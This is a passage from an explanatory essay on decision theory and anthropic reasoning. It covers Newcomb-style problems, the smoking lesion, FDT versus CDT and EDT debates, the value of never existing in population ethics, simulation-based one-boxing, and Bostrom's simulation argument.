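*You're in Newcomb's Box* then replaces Prometheus with natural selection, which it nicknames Azathoth. People exist because their ancestors reproduced. If taking one box can "determine" what a predictor did yesterday, then having many children might, in the same sense, determine that one exists. A consistent one-boxer should therefore make some sacrifices to reproduce, including moral ones, since selection has sometimes favored cheating and violence. HonoreDB, who wrote the post, finds this conclusion repugnant and asks readers to refute it.

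A little algebra shows how large the sacrifices should be. Suppose someone who puts reproduction first had a prior chance q of existing, and someone who doesn't had a chance lower by a fraction d. If putting reproduction first costs c, an updateless agent should do it when

q(V − c) > q(1 − d)V, which simplifies to d > c/V

The chance q cancels, so it doesn't matter how unlikely anyone's birth was. If existing is worth 1,000 and the sacrifice reduces that value by 50, the agent should make it only if refusing would reduce its chance of having existed by more than 5%.

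Many readers replied that natural selection doesn't predict what anyone will decide. It preserves the genes of organisms that reproduced. Plenty of people are childless, and in many species most individuals never reproduce. HonoreDB answered that a predictor doesn't need foresight. Omega could fill the box based on what the most similar past player did, which works as well as a forecast if the resemblance is close enough. That seems right, so the argument depends on how closely people's choices match those of their ancestors.

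Another reader supposed a 95% match between people's choices and their parents'. Someone deciding whether to have children already knows that their parents had at least one, so the probability that the parents reproduced is now 1 however good the match is, and refusing to have children can't lower it. CDT and EDT agents can accept this reply, but it doesn't help a UDT or FDT agent, because it relies on updating on one's own existence, and the same reasoning would lead to taking both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

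A better reply for those agents is that their reasoning on this question is a poor match for their ancestors'. Their ancestors almost certainly never considered whether they owed evolution children. They had children out of desire, custom or accident, and would have done so whatever conclusion this line of thought reached, so d is close to zero. One commenter described a planet where the argument would have force because conditions stay the same for an immense number of generations, no records survive, and each generation has to work everything out afresh.

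This reply depends on the argument being new. Another commenter pointed out that if many generations mistakenly believed the argument and had more children as a result, their descendants might have a real reason to accept it.

HonoreDB later said that parents would have made a better example than evolution. Some parents were justifiably confident about how their child would turn out and wouldn't have had the child otherwise, and some of their expectations were repugnant. Unlike natural selection, parents can think about a particular child. HonoreDB added that the argument would also suggest a way to build an AI that wants to fulfill its creators' intentions.

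### The smoking lesion

One commenter argued that the evolution case is like another standard case, the smoking lesion, rather than Newcomb's problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Smoking itself doesn't cause the cancer, and only 1% of people without the lesion get it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer $1,000,000.

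Suppose 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. An EDT agent then expects a 79.4% chance of cancer if it smokes and a 20.6% chance if it doesn't. It values smoking at $207,000 and refraining at $794,000, so it refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking is worth an extra $1,000 whether or not it has the lesion. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) also questions David Lewis's charge that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of managing the news.

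FDT agents smoke in the smoking lesion problem, although they take one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say the cases differ because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion doesn't. In support, they argue that a CDT agent would commit to taking one box if it could do so before the predictor looked, but would see no point in committing not to smoke.

The commenter compares defying one's reproductive drives to smoking, a gene that disposes people to defy them to the lesion, and having had a lower chance of being born to cancer. If the comparison holds, an FDT agent can ignore evolution when deciding. Someone else objected that a gene might shape a person's whole way of deciding, not just a single urge, which would bring the case closer to Newcomb's problem.

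The same distinction affects the Prometheus case. If Prometheus worked out how each embryo would reason as an adult, FDT agents take one box. If he only checked for a gene that tends to go with taking one box, they should take both, even if his predictions were just as accurate.

William MacAskill objects, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, that there is no sharp line between a mere regularity and a prediction. omnizoid quotes the argument in full. MacAskill starts with a physical process, like the lesion, that tends to cause both one-boxing and money in the box. In this case, an FDT agent takes both boxes. He then makes the process slightly more complicated at each step until it amounts to a predictor. At some point the FDT agent must switch to taking one box, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small physical change could matter.

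Heighn replies in *Defending Functional Decision Theory* that it matters whether something computes the same function as the agent, and someone who merely looks for a lesion does not. Heighn adds that small changes can matter anyway, since a predictor's accuracy may fall below the level at which taking one box is the better choice. But at that level the two options are worth almost the same, so switching between them barely changes the expected payoff. In MacAskill's sequence, the accuracy could stay at 99% throughout, and the FDT agent would still go from preferring two boxes by $1,000 to preferring one box by $979,000.

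*functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* further argues that to apply FDT, an agent must know what a similar but not identical algorithm would have output if the agent's own algorithm had given a different output. If the agent infers this from the correlation between the two algorithms' outputs, it will sometimes refuse to smoke, for example when a second algorithm checks for the lesion and damages the health of those who have it. If the agent is supposed to use something other than correlation, no one has specified what that is.

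FDT has no method for calculating d. This is a serious gap in the evolution case, because ancestors are neither copies of their descendants nor unrelated to them. One commenter thought the relevant correlations between ordinary people are low, but admitted that this was an intuition and that they didn't know how to do the calculation.

### Procreation

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* includes parts of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and a case with no predictor. Someone is deciding whether to have children and knows that doing so would make their own life miserable. They have reason to believe that their father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. They would much rather have a miserable life than not exist.

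In Schwarz's example, an agent must decide whether to have children, knowing that they would make its life miserable. An FDT agent reasons that if FDT advised against having children, its father would probably have had none and it would not exist, so it has children. A CDT agent treats its father's choice as already made, stays childless and has a much better life. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents do worse in this case.

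*Defending Functional Decision Theory* values a childless life at $1,000,000 and a life with children at $100,000. Suppose a father does what his theory advises 99% of the time. For an FDT agent whose father also followed FDT, having children is worth 0.99 × 100,000 = $99,000 ex ante, and staying childless is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000. A CDT agent whose father followed FDT can stay childless and still have had a 99% chance of being born, because FDT advised its father to have children.

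Heighn calls this unfair because the same act, staying childless, goes with a 1% chance of existing for one agent and a 99% chance for the other, only because the father happened to follow FDT. omnizoid answers that the FDT agent could have done better by following CDT. Heighn replies that the agent was choosing whether to have children, not which theory to follow.

To show that the comparison can be reversed, Heighn makes the father a CDT agent and wrongly claims that an FDT child would then live happily while a CDT child would almost certainly not exist. A CDT father would usually have no children, whatever theory his child would have followed, so both children are equally unlikely to exist.

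Heighn's amended version, called Procreation*, works better. Here the father followed the same decision procedure as the child, whatever that is.

| Father's theory | Ex ante value for an FDT child | Ex ante value for a CDT child |
|---|---|---|
| FDT (Schwarz's version) | $99,000, has children | $990,000, stays childless |
| CDT (the reversed version) | $10,000, stays childless | $10,000, stays childless |
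| Same as the child's (Procreation*) | $99,000, has children | $10,000, stays childless |

In the amended version, both agents face the same odds for the same act, and the FDT agent does better ex ante. But any CDT child who exists despite the odds has a life worth $1,000,000, ten times as much as the FDT child's.

One reader of Heighn's post objected that the person choosing already exists. Heighn answered that in that case the father had children, so the child, who decides the same way, must have them too, which leaves little to decide. This answer works only if father and child always make the same choice. If they do so 99% of the time, an existing child can still choose not to have children.

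Other critics doubt that Schwarz's case is possible. They argue that if the child has children for fear of not having been born, the father and grandfather must have done so for the same reason. But the first ancestor in the line had no father who had faced this choice, and so would have stayed childless. Schwarz replied that the child needs only some reason to believe that the father faced the same choice. He said he was willing to be corrected, but wanted to see FDT properly applied to the case.

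A rough attempt is possible. Let r be the prior probability that the father faced the same choice. If he didn't, suppose he had an even chance of having the child, whatever FDT advises. Then

Having children: (0.99r + 0.5(1 − r)) × $100,000

Staying childless: (0.01r + 0.5(1 − r)) × $1,000,000

Having children is better only if r is above about 0.83. At r = 0.5, having children is worth $74,500 and staying childless is worth $255,000. Schwarz is right that his case doesn't lead to a contradiction, but the critics' regress still helps FDT. It gives the child a reason to doubt that one generation after another faced the same choice, and even moderate doubt is enough for an FDT agent to stay childless.

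### Fair problems

The charge of unfairness relies on Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction between fair and unfair problems. Any theory does badly against someone who punishes people for following it. Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. The Prometheus problem is fair by this definition, since Prometheus cared only about which boxes people would take, and Procreation* is fair too. Schwarz's original case is not, because the same act has different prospects under different theories.

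Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their definition of a fair problem needs work. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on how agents act, but the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might not. They think a fair comparison would use a copy of the CDT agent when testing the CDT agent, but they know of no general way to convert one problem into the other. Heighn's amendment to Procreation is such a conversion for a single problem.

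Schwarz objects that the word "depends" already favors one side. A CDT agent can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* also calls it unfair and compares it to a case in which a predictor gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The comparison is weak because that predictor rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz's objection is stronger. He sees no neutral standard by which FDT always wins, and he would rather ask which theory gives better results across many problems, however those problems arose. He concedes that he can't prove this is the right test.

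He also thinks that a designer could get most of the benefits of FDT by changing what a CDT agent wants. Prometheus, for instance, would create a CDT agent that hated taking two boxes. Heighn compares this to repairing a chess program by declaring the opening position a win. The comparison is fair if the aim is to find the best choice for given preferences. But since a CDT agent with the right preferences could also pass a creator's test, passing is no sign that an agent follows FDT.

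The two sides already agree about the payoffs in the Prometheus case, so redefining fairness wouldn't settle it. *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates problems where ignoring an observation benefits the agent that makes the choice from problems like counterfactual mugging, where the benefit goes to other possible selves. The Prometheus case is hard to place in either group, because the person who gives up $100 has the benefit, a life, but would still have it after taking both boxes.

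The reader who told Heighn that the person choosing already exists suggested that the dispute may be about preferences. If the universe has many real branches, an EDT agent might care how many it exists in. It could then take one box even after updating, because doing so is evidence that Prometheus created it in most of the other branches. An EDT agent that cares only about its own branch would take both boxes.

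## The value given to a world without the agent

The Prometheus calculations gave a world without the agent a value of 0, and the choice between one box and both depends on that number. With Prometheus right 90% of the time and V, the value of existing apart from the money, at 1,000, taking one box was worth 990 and taking both was worth 120. If the agent can instead expect a wretched life, with V at −300, one box is worth 0.9 × (−300 + 100) = −180 and both boxes are worth 0.1 × (−300 + 200) = −10. An updateless agent then takes both boxes, because under that policy there is a 90% chance that Prometheus rejected its blueprint.

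The minus sign in −300 means only "worse than absence". *Topics in Population Ethics* (Thomas 2016) explains that an agent's preferences don't settle which outcome has a utility of 0. The preferences fix the other numbers only after someone assigns 0 to one outcome and 1 to a better one. Adding 1,000 to every world therefore changes no choice. But adding 1,000 only to the worlds that contain the agent raises V from −300 to 700, and one box now wins by 720 to 90.

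If absence has value v and Prometheus's accuracy is p, the two policies are worth

One box: v + p(V − v + 100)

Both boxes: v + (1 − p)(V − v + 200)

The v at the front is the same for both, so only V − v matters, which is how much better existing is than not existing. The earlier threshold of −87.5, for p = 0.9, applies to this gap. The gap is irrelevant when a choice doesn't affect the agent's chance of existing, so Armstrong's selfish agents could work out what to pay for a ticket without asking how their zero was chosen. A designer who gives a learning agent zero reward after death has also chosen a v, and this choice can matter because the agent can often affect its chance of dying.

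In principle, an agent's preferences between gambles reveal v, the value it gives to a world without it. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a guaranteed existence worth 40 and a coin toss that leads to either an existence worth 100 or never existing. Then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5v = 40, so v is −20. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could have a self-interested reason for such a preference, because they deny that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing.

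### Can existing be better than never existing?

The best-known argument against the comparison comes from John Broome, whom *The Value of Existence* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) quotes. If it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no one for it to be worse for. Derek Parfit accepted this step. He held that causing someone to exist can be good for that person, but did not call it better for them than never existing.

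Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, divide the argument into three premises:

- If one outcome is better for a person than another, the other is worse for her.
- A comparison that holds for her would still hold whichever of the two outcomes came about.
- Nothing can be better or worse for someone who never exists.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the premise that the comparison must hold in both outcomes. "Better for" relates two states of affairs and a person, and they assume that a relation holds only if all its terms exist. States of affairs are abstract and exist whether or not they come about, so when a woman is alive, all three terms exist and her life can be better for her than never having lived. Had she never lived, one term would have been missing, so never having lived would not have been worse for her. *Glad to be alive* (2023) also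 defends such comparisons for people who exist.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve object that this lets a comparison be true at one time and not at another. If parents are still deciding whether to conceive a child who would have an awful life, it seems right that not existing would be better for the child. But on Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view, this stops being true once the parents have irrevocably decided against conceiving. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve instead allow comparisons for people who never exist, provided they would have existed in one of the outcomes under discussion. They argue that we can talk about the children Nelson would have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar, much as we can talk about how the Pope's life would have gone if he had married. The analogy seems strained because the Pope, unlike those children, exists.

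An agent facing Prometheus's boxes exists, so the narrower view is enough for it to compare its life with never having lived. A designer who picks v before deciding whether to build the agent needs Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's view or some other basis for that value.

Neither Arrhenius and Rabinowicz nor Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assign a level of well-being to a person who never exists. Melinda Roberts assigns zero, arguing that such a person has no properties and that having none adds up to zero well-being. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that having zero well-being is itself a property. They suggest asking what a guardian angel would prefer for the person's sake. The angel would prefer no life to a miserable one and a good life to none, without assigning nonexistence any level of well-being. They admit that this may be circular as a definition, if "for her sake" just means "with a view to what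 is better for her". Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve need only a level of well-being at which living is exactly as good for the person as never existing, and V equals v for a life at that level.

Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, argue that the metaphysical case against comparison proves too much, since it would imply that no world is better than any other for anybody. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz notice a similar difficulty with all incompatible outcomes. A woman can't both marry and stay single, so the two events never coexist and can't stand in any relation, yet people compare them all the time. This seems a good reason not to treat Broome's argument as decisive. Still, *Person-affecting utilitarianism* finds the metaphysical commitments of comparison problematic, and Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, call the question controversial. They write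 Ω for nonexistence to distinguish it from a life with a neutral welfare of 0.

Many people also hold a view about procreation that no single value of v can express. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) argues that we have a strong moral reason not to create a miserable person but no reason to create a happy one just because they would be happy. If v is 0, creating a life worth 10 is a gain of 10. Frick avoids this result by making our reasons to give people well-being conditional on their existing. An agent that took the same view of its own creation would count a bad life as a loss but a good life as no gain, so it would take both boxes from Prometheus whether V was −300 or 1,000.

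One way to get this asymmetry is to count only the welfare of people who actually exist, but Campbell and Kaczmarek explain why that is unstable. Suppose someone must create either a person with an awful life or a different person with an even worse one. Only the person they create then counts, and the other option would have spared that person from existing. So whichever option they choose is wrong, and the other would have been permissible.

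### An observer who might not exist

The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi proposed judging a society by asking how good it would be to have an equal chance of being anyone in it. Thomas supports this test with an argument about two people, Ann and Bob, who will have lives worth x and y. If it doesn't matter which of them gets which life, letting a coin decide is just as good. So is a coin toss that gives them both x or both y, because each still has the same chances. Ann and Bob now face the same gamble, so their situation is as good as that gamble is for each of them. An egalitarian may object that the second toss is better than the first because it guarantees equality. Thomas replies that the egalitarian would then have to accept a slightly worse gamble for both people to secure that equality.

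The test becomes harder to apply when societies differ in size. Suppose there are 100 possible people, and either 10 of them will exist with lives worth 10 each, or 20 will exist with lives worth 6 each. The observer has an equal chance of being any of the 100.

| Treatment of nonexistence | 10 people at 10 | 20 people at 6 | Better group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Larger |
| Counts as v | 1.0 + 0.9v | 1.2 + 0.8v | Smaller if v is above 2 |
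| Dropped, by conditioning on existing | 10 | 6 | Smaller |

John Rawls and Harsanyi both assumed that the observer is certain to exist, which favors a high average. Such an observer would prefer a world with one person at 100 to a world with a hundred people at 99. Gregory Kavka objected in 1975 that this assumption is biased against people who might or might not exist. His observer has an equal chance of being anyone who exists in either alternative, and nonexistence counts as 0. In the example, if the 10 people are also among the 20, the averages become 5 and 6, so the observer still prefers the larger group. The 80 people who exist in neither alternative add the same amount to both totals, so leaving them out doesn't change the ranking.

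It is odd to ask an observer to doubt their own existence. Kavka suggested that the observer could instead choose on behalf of a client who may never exist, as people sometimes choose for the sake of possible descendants. Thomas thinks this is about right, but would rather drop the observer and ask directly how good the gamble is for an individual.

Setting the value of nonexistence, v, to 0 leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten lives worth 10 each add up to 100, so 100,001 lives worth 0.001 each are better, though each is barely worth living. Setting v above 0.001 blocks this case, but then adding a life worth living can lower the total. Thomas thinks this is close to inconsistent if v measures how good nonexistence is for the person. If v only measures how the person's absence affects the value of the world, he finds the result strange but consistent.

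Conditioning on existence makes v unnecessary because it sets k to 0 in the general formula for absent worlds. An agent that conditions this way therefore takes both of Prometheus's boxes whatever V is. Thomas gives an example in which conditioning looks right. Someone has a frozen embryo that would become Jill, whose life would be worth 10, and can either incubate it or toss a coin to decide whether to incubate it. If nonexistence is worth 0, incubating is worth 10 to Jill and the coin toss is worth 5, so even a guaranteed life worth 6 is better for her than the toss. Thomas's intuition is that incubating and tossing are equally good for Jill and that the guaranteed 6 is worse than either, as conditioning implies. But combined with the impartial observer, conditioning leads to a form of average utilitarianism, which he thinks has very serious problems.

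It is worse to hold that two prospects can never be compared if they give a person different chances of existing. Suppose a vitamin in early pregnancy would raise the value of Jill's life from 1 to 10 while lowering her chance of being born from 95.01% to 95%. If absence counts as 0, the expected value for Jill is 9.5 with the vitamin and about 0.95 without it. If we condition on her being born, the values are 10 and 1. Someone who rejects all such comparisons can't recommend the vitamin for Jill's sake or advise a selfish agent facing Prometheus.

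Conditioning also needs a rule for groups that may or may not exist. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, describe observers who follow EDT and treat their choice as evidence of the principles their society follows. Their own existence is already certain, so no choice can be evidence against it. In one case, the first generation can save nothing and live at 5. If it saves, it lives at 1, with an even chance that a second generation of the same size exists and lives at 13. Saving can be worth three different amounts:

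| Method | Value of saving | Compared with 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average each generation's expected welfare, given that it exists | (1 + 13)/2 = 7 | Save |
| Treat the three possible positions as equally likely | (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5 | Indifferent |
| Average within each outcome, then weight outcomes by their chances | ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4 | Don't save |

Treating all positions as equally likely matches the credences of the self-indication assumption (SIA), while averaging within each outcome first matches the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with everyone in the reference class. Someone who avoids assigning a value to their own absence therefore still has to choose between the two update rules.

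Gustafsson and Mogensen prefer averaging within outcomes, because both other methods can lead a generation to choose a plan that is worse for it whatever happens. Suppose the first generation can take a gamble that pays 1 or 17 at even odds, with no descendants. An alternative gamble pays 18 instead of 17, and instead of 1 it offers a choice between living alone at 2 and creating a second generation, so that the two live at 2 and 4. Observers who treat positions as equally likely would create the second generation, since an average of 3 is better than 2. Foreseeing this, they value the alternative at (2 + 4 + 18)/3 = 8 and choose the original gamble, which is worth 9. Yet by taking the alternative and staying childless, they could have had 2 or 18 instead of 1 or 17. Observers who average within outcomes value the alternative at (3 + 18)/2 = 10.5, so they take it.

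This objection is strong if observers should judge whole plans. It is weaker for someone who, like DiGiovanni, judges only the actions available at the time, because these observers can't bind themselves to stay childless.

### Values about the world

Decision theory requires preferences, whereas Broome's argument concerns what is good *for* someone. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report, Broome points out that a person can prefer one history of the world to another even if she does not exist in one of them. His theory of population ranks worlds by how good they are overall, so it can count Jill's existence as an improvement without implying that it is better for Jill.

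An agent can rank worlds in the same way. Suppose it cares only about how many trees grow, would plant 1,000 if it existed, and would spend each dollar from Prometheus on planting one more tree. If nobody plants any trees when Prometheus rejects its blueprint, v is 0, so taking one box is worth 990 trees and taking both is worth 120, as before. If he instead makes a better gardener who plants 1,200, v is 1,200. Taking one box is then worth 990 + 0.1 × 1,200 = 1,110 trees, and taking both is worth 120 + 0.9 × 1,200 = 1,200. The agent should take both boxes, and it can work this out without deciding whether existing is good for it.

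A purely selfish agent can't get v this way. If Broome is right, its own good gives it no basis for ranking a world without it above or below one with it, so it must either condition on existing or add a preference that doesn't come from self-interest. An agent that cares about both trees and its own comfort can count the trees in a world without it, but has the same difficulty assigning a value to its comfort there.

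People's views about their own existence are often not selfish in this sense. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe a man whose life has been mostly struggle and suffering, but who would reasonably feel insulted if a neighbor said it was not worth living. He may value his existence because he treated others well and pursued noble aims, or because he believes he is part of God's plan. A repentant villain who has enjoyed his life may think it would have been better if he had never lived.

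Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hesitate to build such views into public policy, because creating members of a sect that thinks highly of its own existence would then count for more than creating equally well-off people elsewhere. An agent that is only making its own choice doesn't have this problem, but its choice can depend heavily on what else happens if it doesn't exist. Suppose a tree-loving agent would do 300 trees' worth of damage by existing. With v at 0, it takes both boxes, as in the case where V was −300. If Prometheus cuts down 500 trees whenever he rejects a blueprint, one box is worth −230 and both boxes are worth −460, so the agent takes one box.

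## Agents that may be simulations or predictions

If Prometheus made his predictions by running a detailed simulation of each embryo's adult life, someone facing his two boxes can't be sure that they are the living person. The simulated person would also see two boxes and hear the story about blueprints. A world in which Prometheus rejected the blueprint would then contain a simulated instance of the agent, whose choice would have caused the rejection.

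This possibility can change what an updating agent does. Suppose that when the engineer's coin lands tails, she makes her prediction by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that the coin landed heads. An agent that hears "heads" and is asked for 10 units could be the built agent on heads or the simulated one on tails. There is one instance of the agent either way, so halfers and thirders both give each possibility a credence of 1/2. If the agent is the built one, paying loses 10 units. If it is the simulated one, paying makes the engineer give 100 units to the agent's cause. A CDT agent therefore values paying at ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45, the same as the ex ante value. The agent has updated on all its evidence, but that evidence no longer rules out tails, because the simulated agent would have the same evidence.

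### One-boxing for causal reasons

Cooper and colleagues study this approach in Newcomb's problem, where several earlier writers had suggested it. If the predictor simulates the agent once, the agent can give a credence of 1/2 to being the simulation. As the simulation, it causes the predictor to fill the opaque box by taking one box, which is worth $1,000,000. As the real agent, it loses $1,000 by leaving the transparent box. For a CDT agent, taking one box is therefore better by

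½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500

The simulation never gets to spend the money, so this calculation holds only if the simulation cares about what the real agent receives. An agent that wanted money only for whichever instance it was would gain nothing from its choice if it were the simulation, and would still take both boxes.

The credences are harder to settle when the predictor is only 75% accurate. Before the prediction, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a fair coin. On heads, she fills the box with probability ½. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. This gives her an accuracy of ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 75%.

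The agent now has the same problem as Sleeping Beauty, with one instance on heads and two on tails. A halfer keeps the credence in tails at 1/2 and splits it evenly between the two tails instances, so the credence in being the simulation is 1/4. A thirder gives each of the three possible instances the same credence, so the credence in being the simulation is 1/3.

| | Credence in being the simulation | Advantage of one box under CDT |
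|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/4 | ¼ × 1,000,000 − ¾ × 1,000 = $249,250 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | ⅓ × 1,000,000 − ⅔ × 1,000 = $332,667 |

The thirder and the halfer both take one box. For the thirder, the advantage of one-boxing is the ex ante advantage of $499,000 divided by 1.5, the expected number of instances of the agent. In this problem a thirder therefore always favors the option that is better ex ante, but a halfer may not. If the predictor simulates the agent with probability s, the thirder's credence in being the simulation is s/(1 + s), and one-boxing is better when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, the same threshold as for EDT. The halfer's credence is s/2, which gives a threshold of about 50.1%. If the predictor's accuracy is between these thresholds, a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes even though one-boxing is better ex ante.

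### Compatible with the best policy

Generalised thirding extends the thirder's rule to any problem with copies. The agent's credence in being at a given position is the expected number of times that position occurs, divided by the expected total number of positions. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that the best ex ante policy is compatible with CDT and generalised thirding whenever everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent.

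"Compatible" here means ratifiable, the equilibrium standard from the Sleeping Beauty problem. A policy is ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to abandon it at any one instance. Mathematically, shifting the policy slightly towards any act must not raise its ex ante value, to a first approximation. The best policy passes this test, but so does Beauty's bad policy of never pressing the button.

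Cooper and colleagues show that even the worst policy can pass. In their example, the twins Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank and must each cooperate with the other or defect. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only Theodora defects. Theodora makes her choice twice, with a drug to make her forget the first time, and defecting at either waking counts as defecting. Dorothea can randomize, and she believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

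F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, each time she woke, she simulated Dorothea three times, then did what most of the simulations did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore suppose that there are six simulations of her and one real Dorothea, and assign a credence of 1/7 to being the real one. The ex ante value of her policy is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

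| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Ex ante value | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 (the worst) | Yes |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 (the best) | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

If Dorothea expects to defect every time, she has no reason to cooperate in a simulation, because one cooperator can't change the majority when the other two defect. This policy is the worst one, but it is ratifiable because the value is flat at its lowest point, just as it is at its highest. CDT with generalised thirding lets Dorothea keep to the best policy if she already expects to follow it, but doesn't require her to expect it. An updateless agent compares the policies directly and cooperates 88% of the time.

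Some kinds of dependence don't match any finite number of simulated choices. In another version, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random one time in five, and the chance that Theodora cooperates at both wakings equals the chance that the drugged Dorothea cooperates. Theodora's chance of cooperating at each waking is then √(0.8p + 0.1), and no fixed number of simulations yields a square root exactly. For such cases Cooper and colleagues introduce "generalised generalised thirding":

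P(position) ∝ ρ · (expected number of times the position occurs)

The weight ρ reflects how strongly behavior at that position responds to small changes in the agent's policy. A second function describes what happens there if the agent chooses a given act, since Dorothea's choice may only make Theodora somewhat more likely to cooperate. In this version, suitable weights are 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for each of Theodora's two wakings, so Dorothea's credence that she is herself is 0.8/(0.8 + 4) = 1/6. As herself, she loses 2 by cooperating. As Theodora, she raises the chance of cooperation at both wakings by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. Cooperating is therefore better by 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, and always cooperating is also the best policy ex ante.

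Under the extended rule, the best ex ante policy is ratifiable whenever the behavior of everything that depends on the agent varies smoothly with the agent's policy. The earlier weakness remains, because bad policies can also be ratifiable.

The method fails when a tiny change in policy can abruptly change the outcome. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy reasons that if it is the predictor's forecast, its choice makes no difference because the real agent won't drink anyway, and that if it is the real agent, the wine is safe and it should drink. It therefore has a reason to drink, so the best policy isn't ratifiable.

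Cooper and colleagues prove that no adjustment of the agent's credences can fix this, provided the agent gives some credence to being the real drinker and none to situations its policy rules out. An updateless agent has no difficulty with the wine, because it doesn't evaluate its options on the assumption that the bottle is safe. The approach can also fail if the choices made at different positions aren't independent once the policies are fixed.

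### The simulation argument

Few people will ever meet Newcomb's predictor, but Bostrom has argued that anyone might be living in a simulation. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes that simulated people could be conscious and that a technologically mature civilization would have enormous computing power. By his estimate, simulating all of human mental history would take at most about 10^36 operations, and a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 a second, enough for a million such histories every second. He concludes that at least one of these is true:

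- Almost no civilizations at our stage survive to technological maturity.
- Almost no mature civilizations devote much of their computing power to simulating their ancestors.
- Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

If a fraction f of civilizations reach maturity, a fraction g of those want to run such simulations, and those that do run N each on average, then Bostrom's formula for the simulated share of people is

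fgN / (fgN + 1)

If f and g are both 1% and N is a million, the share is 100/101, or about 99%. In the first two alternatives, f or g is small enough to offset N.

Carlsmith notes that the formula can go wrong if the civilizations that run simulations are unusually small. Suppose one civilization has 10 early members and simulates them 1,000 times, while another has a billion and simulates nobody. The formula gives 500/501 as the share of people who are simulated, but the true share is about 1 in 100,000. Bostrom and a co-author have proposed repairs.

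Suppose someone knows that a fraction x of people with human experiences are simulated, and has no information suggesting that their own experiences are more likely to belong to one group than the other. In the last step of the argument, Bostrom holds that their credence in being simulated should be x. This doesn't show that anybody is simulated, since the first two alternatives may be true. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom at first suggested dividing one's credence evenly among the three alternatives, and later put the chance of being simulated at around 20%.

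Carlsmith thinks the estimates about computers make the argument needlessly vulnerable. A simulator could save effort by faking the stars, so anyone who takes the argument seriously has to doubt astronomy. It is then unclear why they should still trust what physics implies about the power of planet-sized computers. And if they are simulated, their physics may not describe the universe that contains the computer.

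Carlsmith's own version leaves out the estimates and keeps a constraint on credences. Nobody should have much confidence that they are unsimulated while nearly everybody in their position is simulated. Someone who supposes that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by 999,999 to 1 should, on that supposition, give at most a one-in-a-million chance to being unsimulated. He imagines a scientist about to press a button that will create a billion simulations with exactly her experiences, including being about to press the button. It would be odd for her to feel sure both that the button will work and that she is the original. Carlsmith thinks it would be just as odd if the simulations differed only in the random specks of light they saw.

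Even this version leaves open how likely it is that anyone is simulated. Teruji Thomas has argued that it may be "almost certain". Suppose someone thinks that if they are unsimulated, there is a 1% chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by a billion to one. By Carlsmith's constraint, they should then think they are at least ten million times more likely to be simulated than not. Carlsmith replies that they can lower the 1% instead, since they arrived at it before considering the argument. He admits that he doesn't know where their credences should end up.

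His constraint applies to broad groups, such as everyone who seems to live early in their civilization's history. Most people in such a group are not instances of one another. An estimate of how likely a modern office worker is to be simulated may include simulated medieval farmers, but those farmers won't make the same choices as the office worker.

### Short lives and high stakes

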